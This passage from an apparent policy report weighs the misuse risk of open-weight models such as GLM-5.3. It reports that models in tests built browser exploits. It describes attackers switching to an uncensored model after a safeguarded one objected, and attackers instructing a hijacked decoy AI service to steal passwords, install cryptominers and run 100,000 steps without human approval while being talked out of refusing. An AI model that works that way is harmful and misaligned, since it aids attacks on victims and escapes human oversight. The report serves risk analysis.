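Laboratory tests on isolated machines show what attackers could do. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Vonk also describes an Anthropic researcher who let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

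There is much less public evidence of real attacks with open-weight models. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026. That was only 39 days after the weights came out, and victims often don't know which tools an attacker used.

The Talos logs include one clear case of an attacker switching to an uncensored model, which completed the task, after a model with safeguards objected. But Talos mainly studied cloud services, whose tools leave logs on the user's machine. The logs are good evidence that criminals misuse closed models, but they can't show whether criminals use open-weight models less.

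Some attackers use other people's copies of a model. In summer 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that attackers instructed it to find targets, steal passwords and install software that mines cryptocurrency. They told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. Attackers who take over such a service avoid both the computing bill and the risk of an account ban.

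The decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but most only probed for exposed services or tried stolen passwords for them. Symantec didn't carry out the instructions, so the case shows only an attempted break-in. The case also isn't only about open weights, because the attackers were looking for companies' paid accounts with closed models as well as privately run models, and their instructions tried to persuade a commercial model not to refuse.

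The best-documented harm from open-weight models so far is the sexual imagery that Kapoor and colleagues describe, which has harmed real people. Large-scale hacking is still mostly a forecast. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects criminals to manage teams of AI agents that break into networks with little supervision. There seems to be no public evidence linking an open-weight language model to a biological attack.

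### How much risk does a release add?

Defenders of open weights argue that the right measure is marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and closed models, so Kapoor and colleagues propose a way to assess how much risk a release adds. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could reduce it, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete.

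When they applied the method themselves, the added risk varied by threat. In early 2024, open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. For sexual imagery, the added risk was considerable and hard to defend against, so the method doesn't always support openness.

The finding about hacking needs updating. It rested on the assumptions that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, and that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. An open-weight model that almost matches Mythos Preview at building attacks puts both in doubt. In the Talos logs, safeguards barely stopped criminals, which supports the argument in another way because it makes a closed model a less safe alternative.

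Marginal risk also depends on what other developers have already released. Moonshot could say that Kimi added little risk because DeepSeek's model was already available, and DeepSeek could later say the same about its next model because Kimi was available. Each might be right about its own release while the total risk kept rising. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't enough to determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits.

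### Defence, research and concentrated power

Defenders benefit from open weights too, as Fasano and colleagues accept. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 break-in, and Cisco has released small open-weight models, called Antares, that search code for flaws. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, but Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this claim overstated. Wider access to closed models could replace much of the help open models give defenders, but a company that can't send its data to an outside service would still need a model it can run itself.

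Openness also helps safety research. UK AISI says that some of its work on model transparency requires access to weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers can't repeat an experiment after a closed developer has retired the model. The usual reply is that much of this research doesn't need the strongest available model. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, used models far too weak to be dangerous. But a protection that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so some researchers need access to powerful models. A developer could provide that access privately, but it could then choose who examines its model.

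The last argument for open models is that, without them, a few companies could control the best models and decide what everyone else may ask and at what price. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

Open weights only partly solve this problem, because a handful of companies still train the strongest models and even fewer make the chips. Holding back one dangerous capability for a few months concentrates power much less than a general ban would, because everyone can keep using earlier models. But somebody has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to release, and a closed developer would profit if many were held back.
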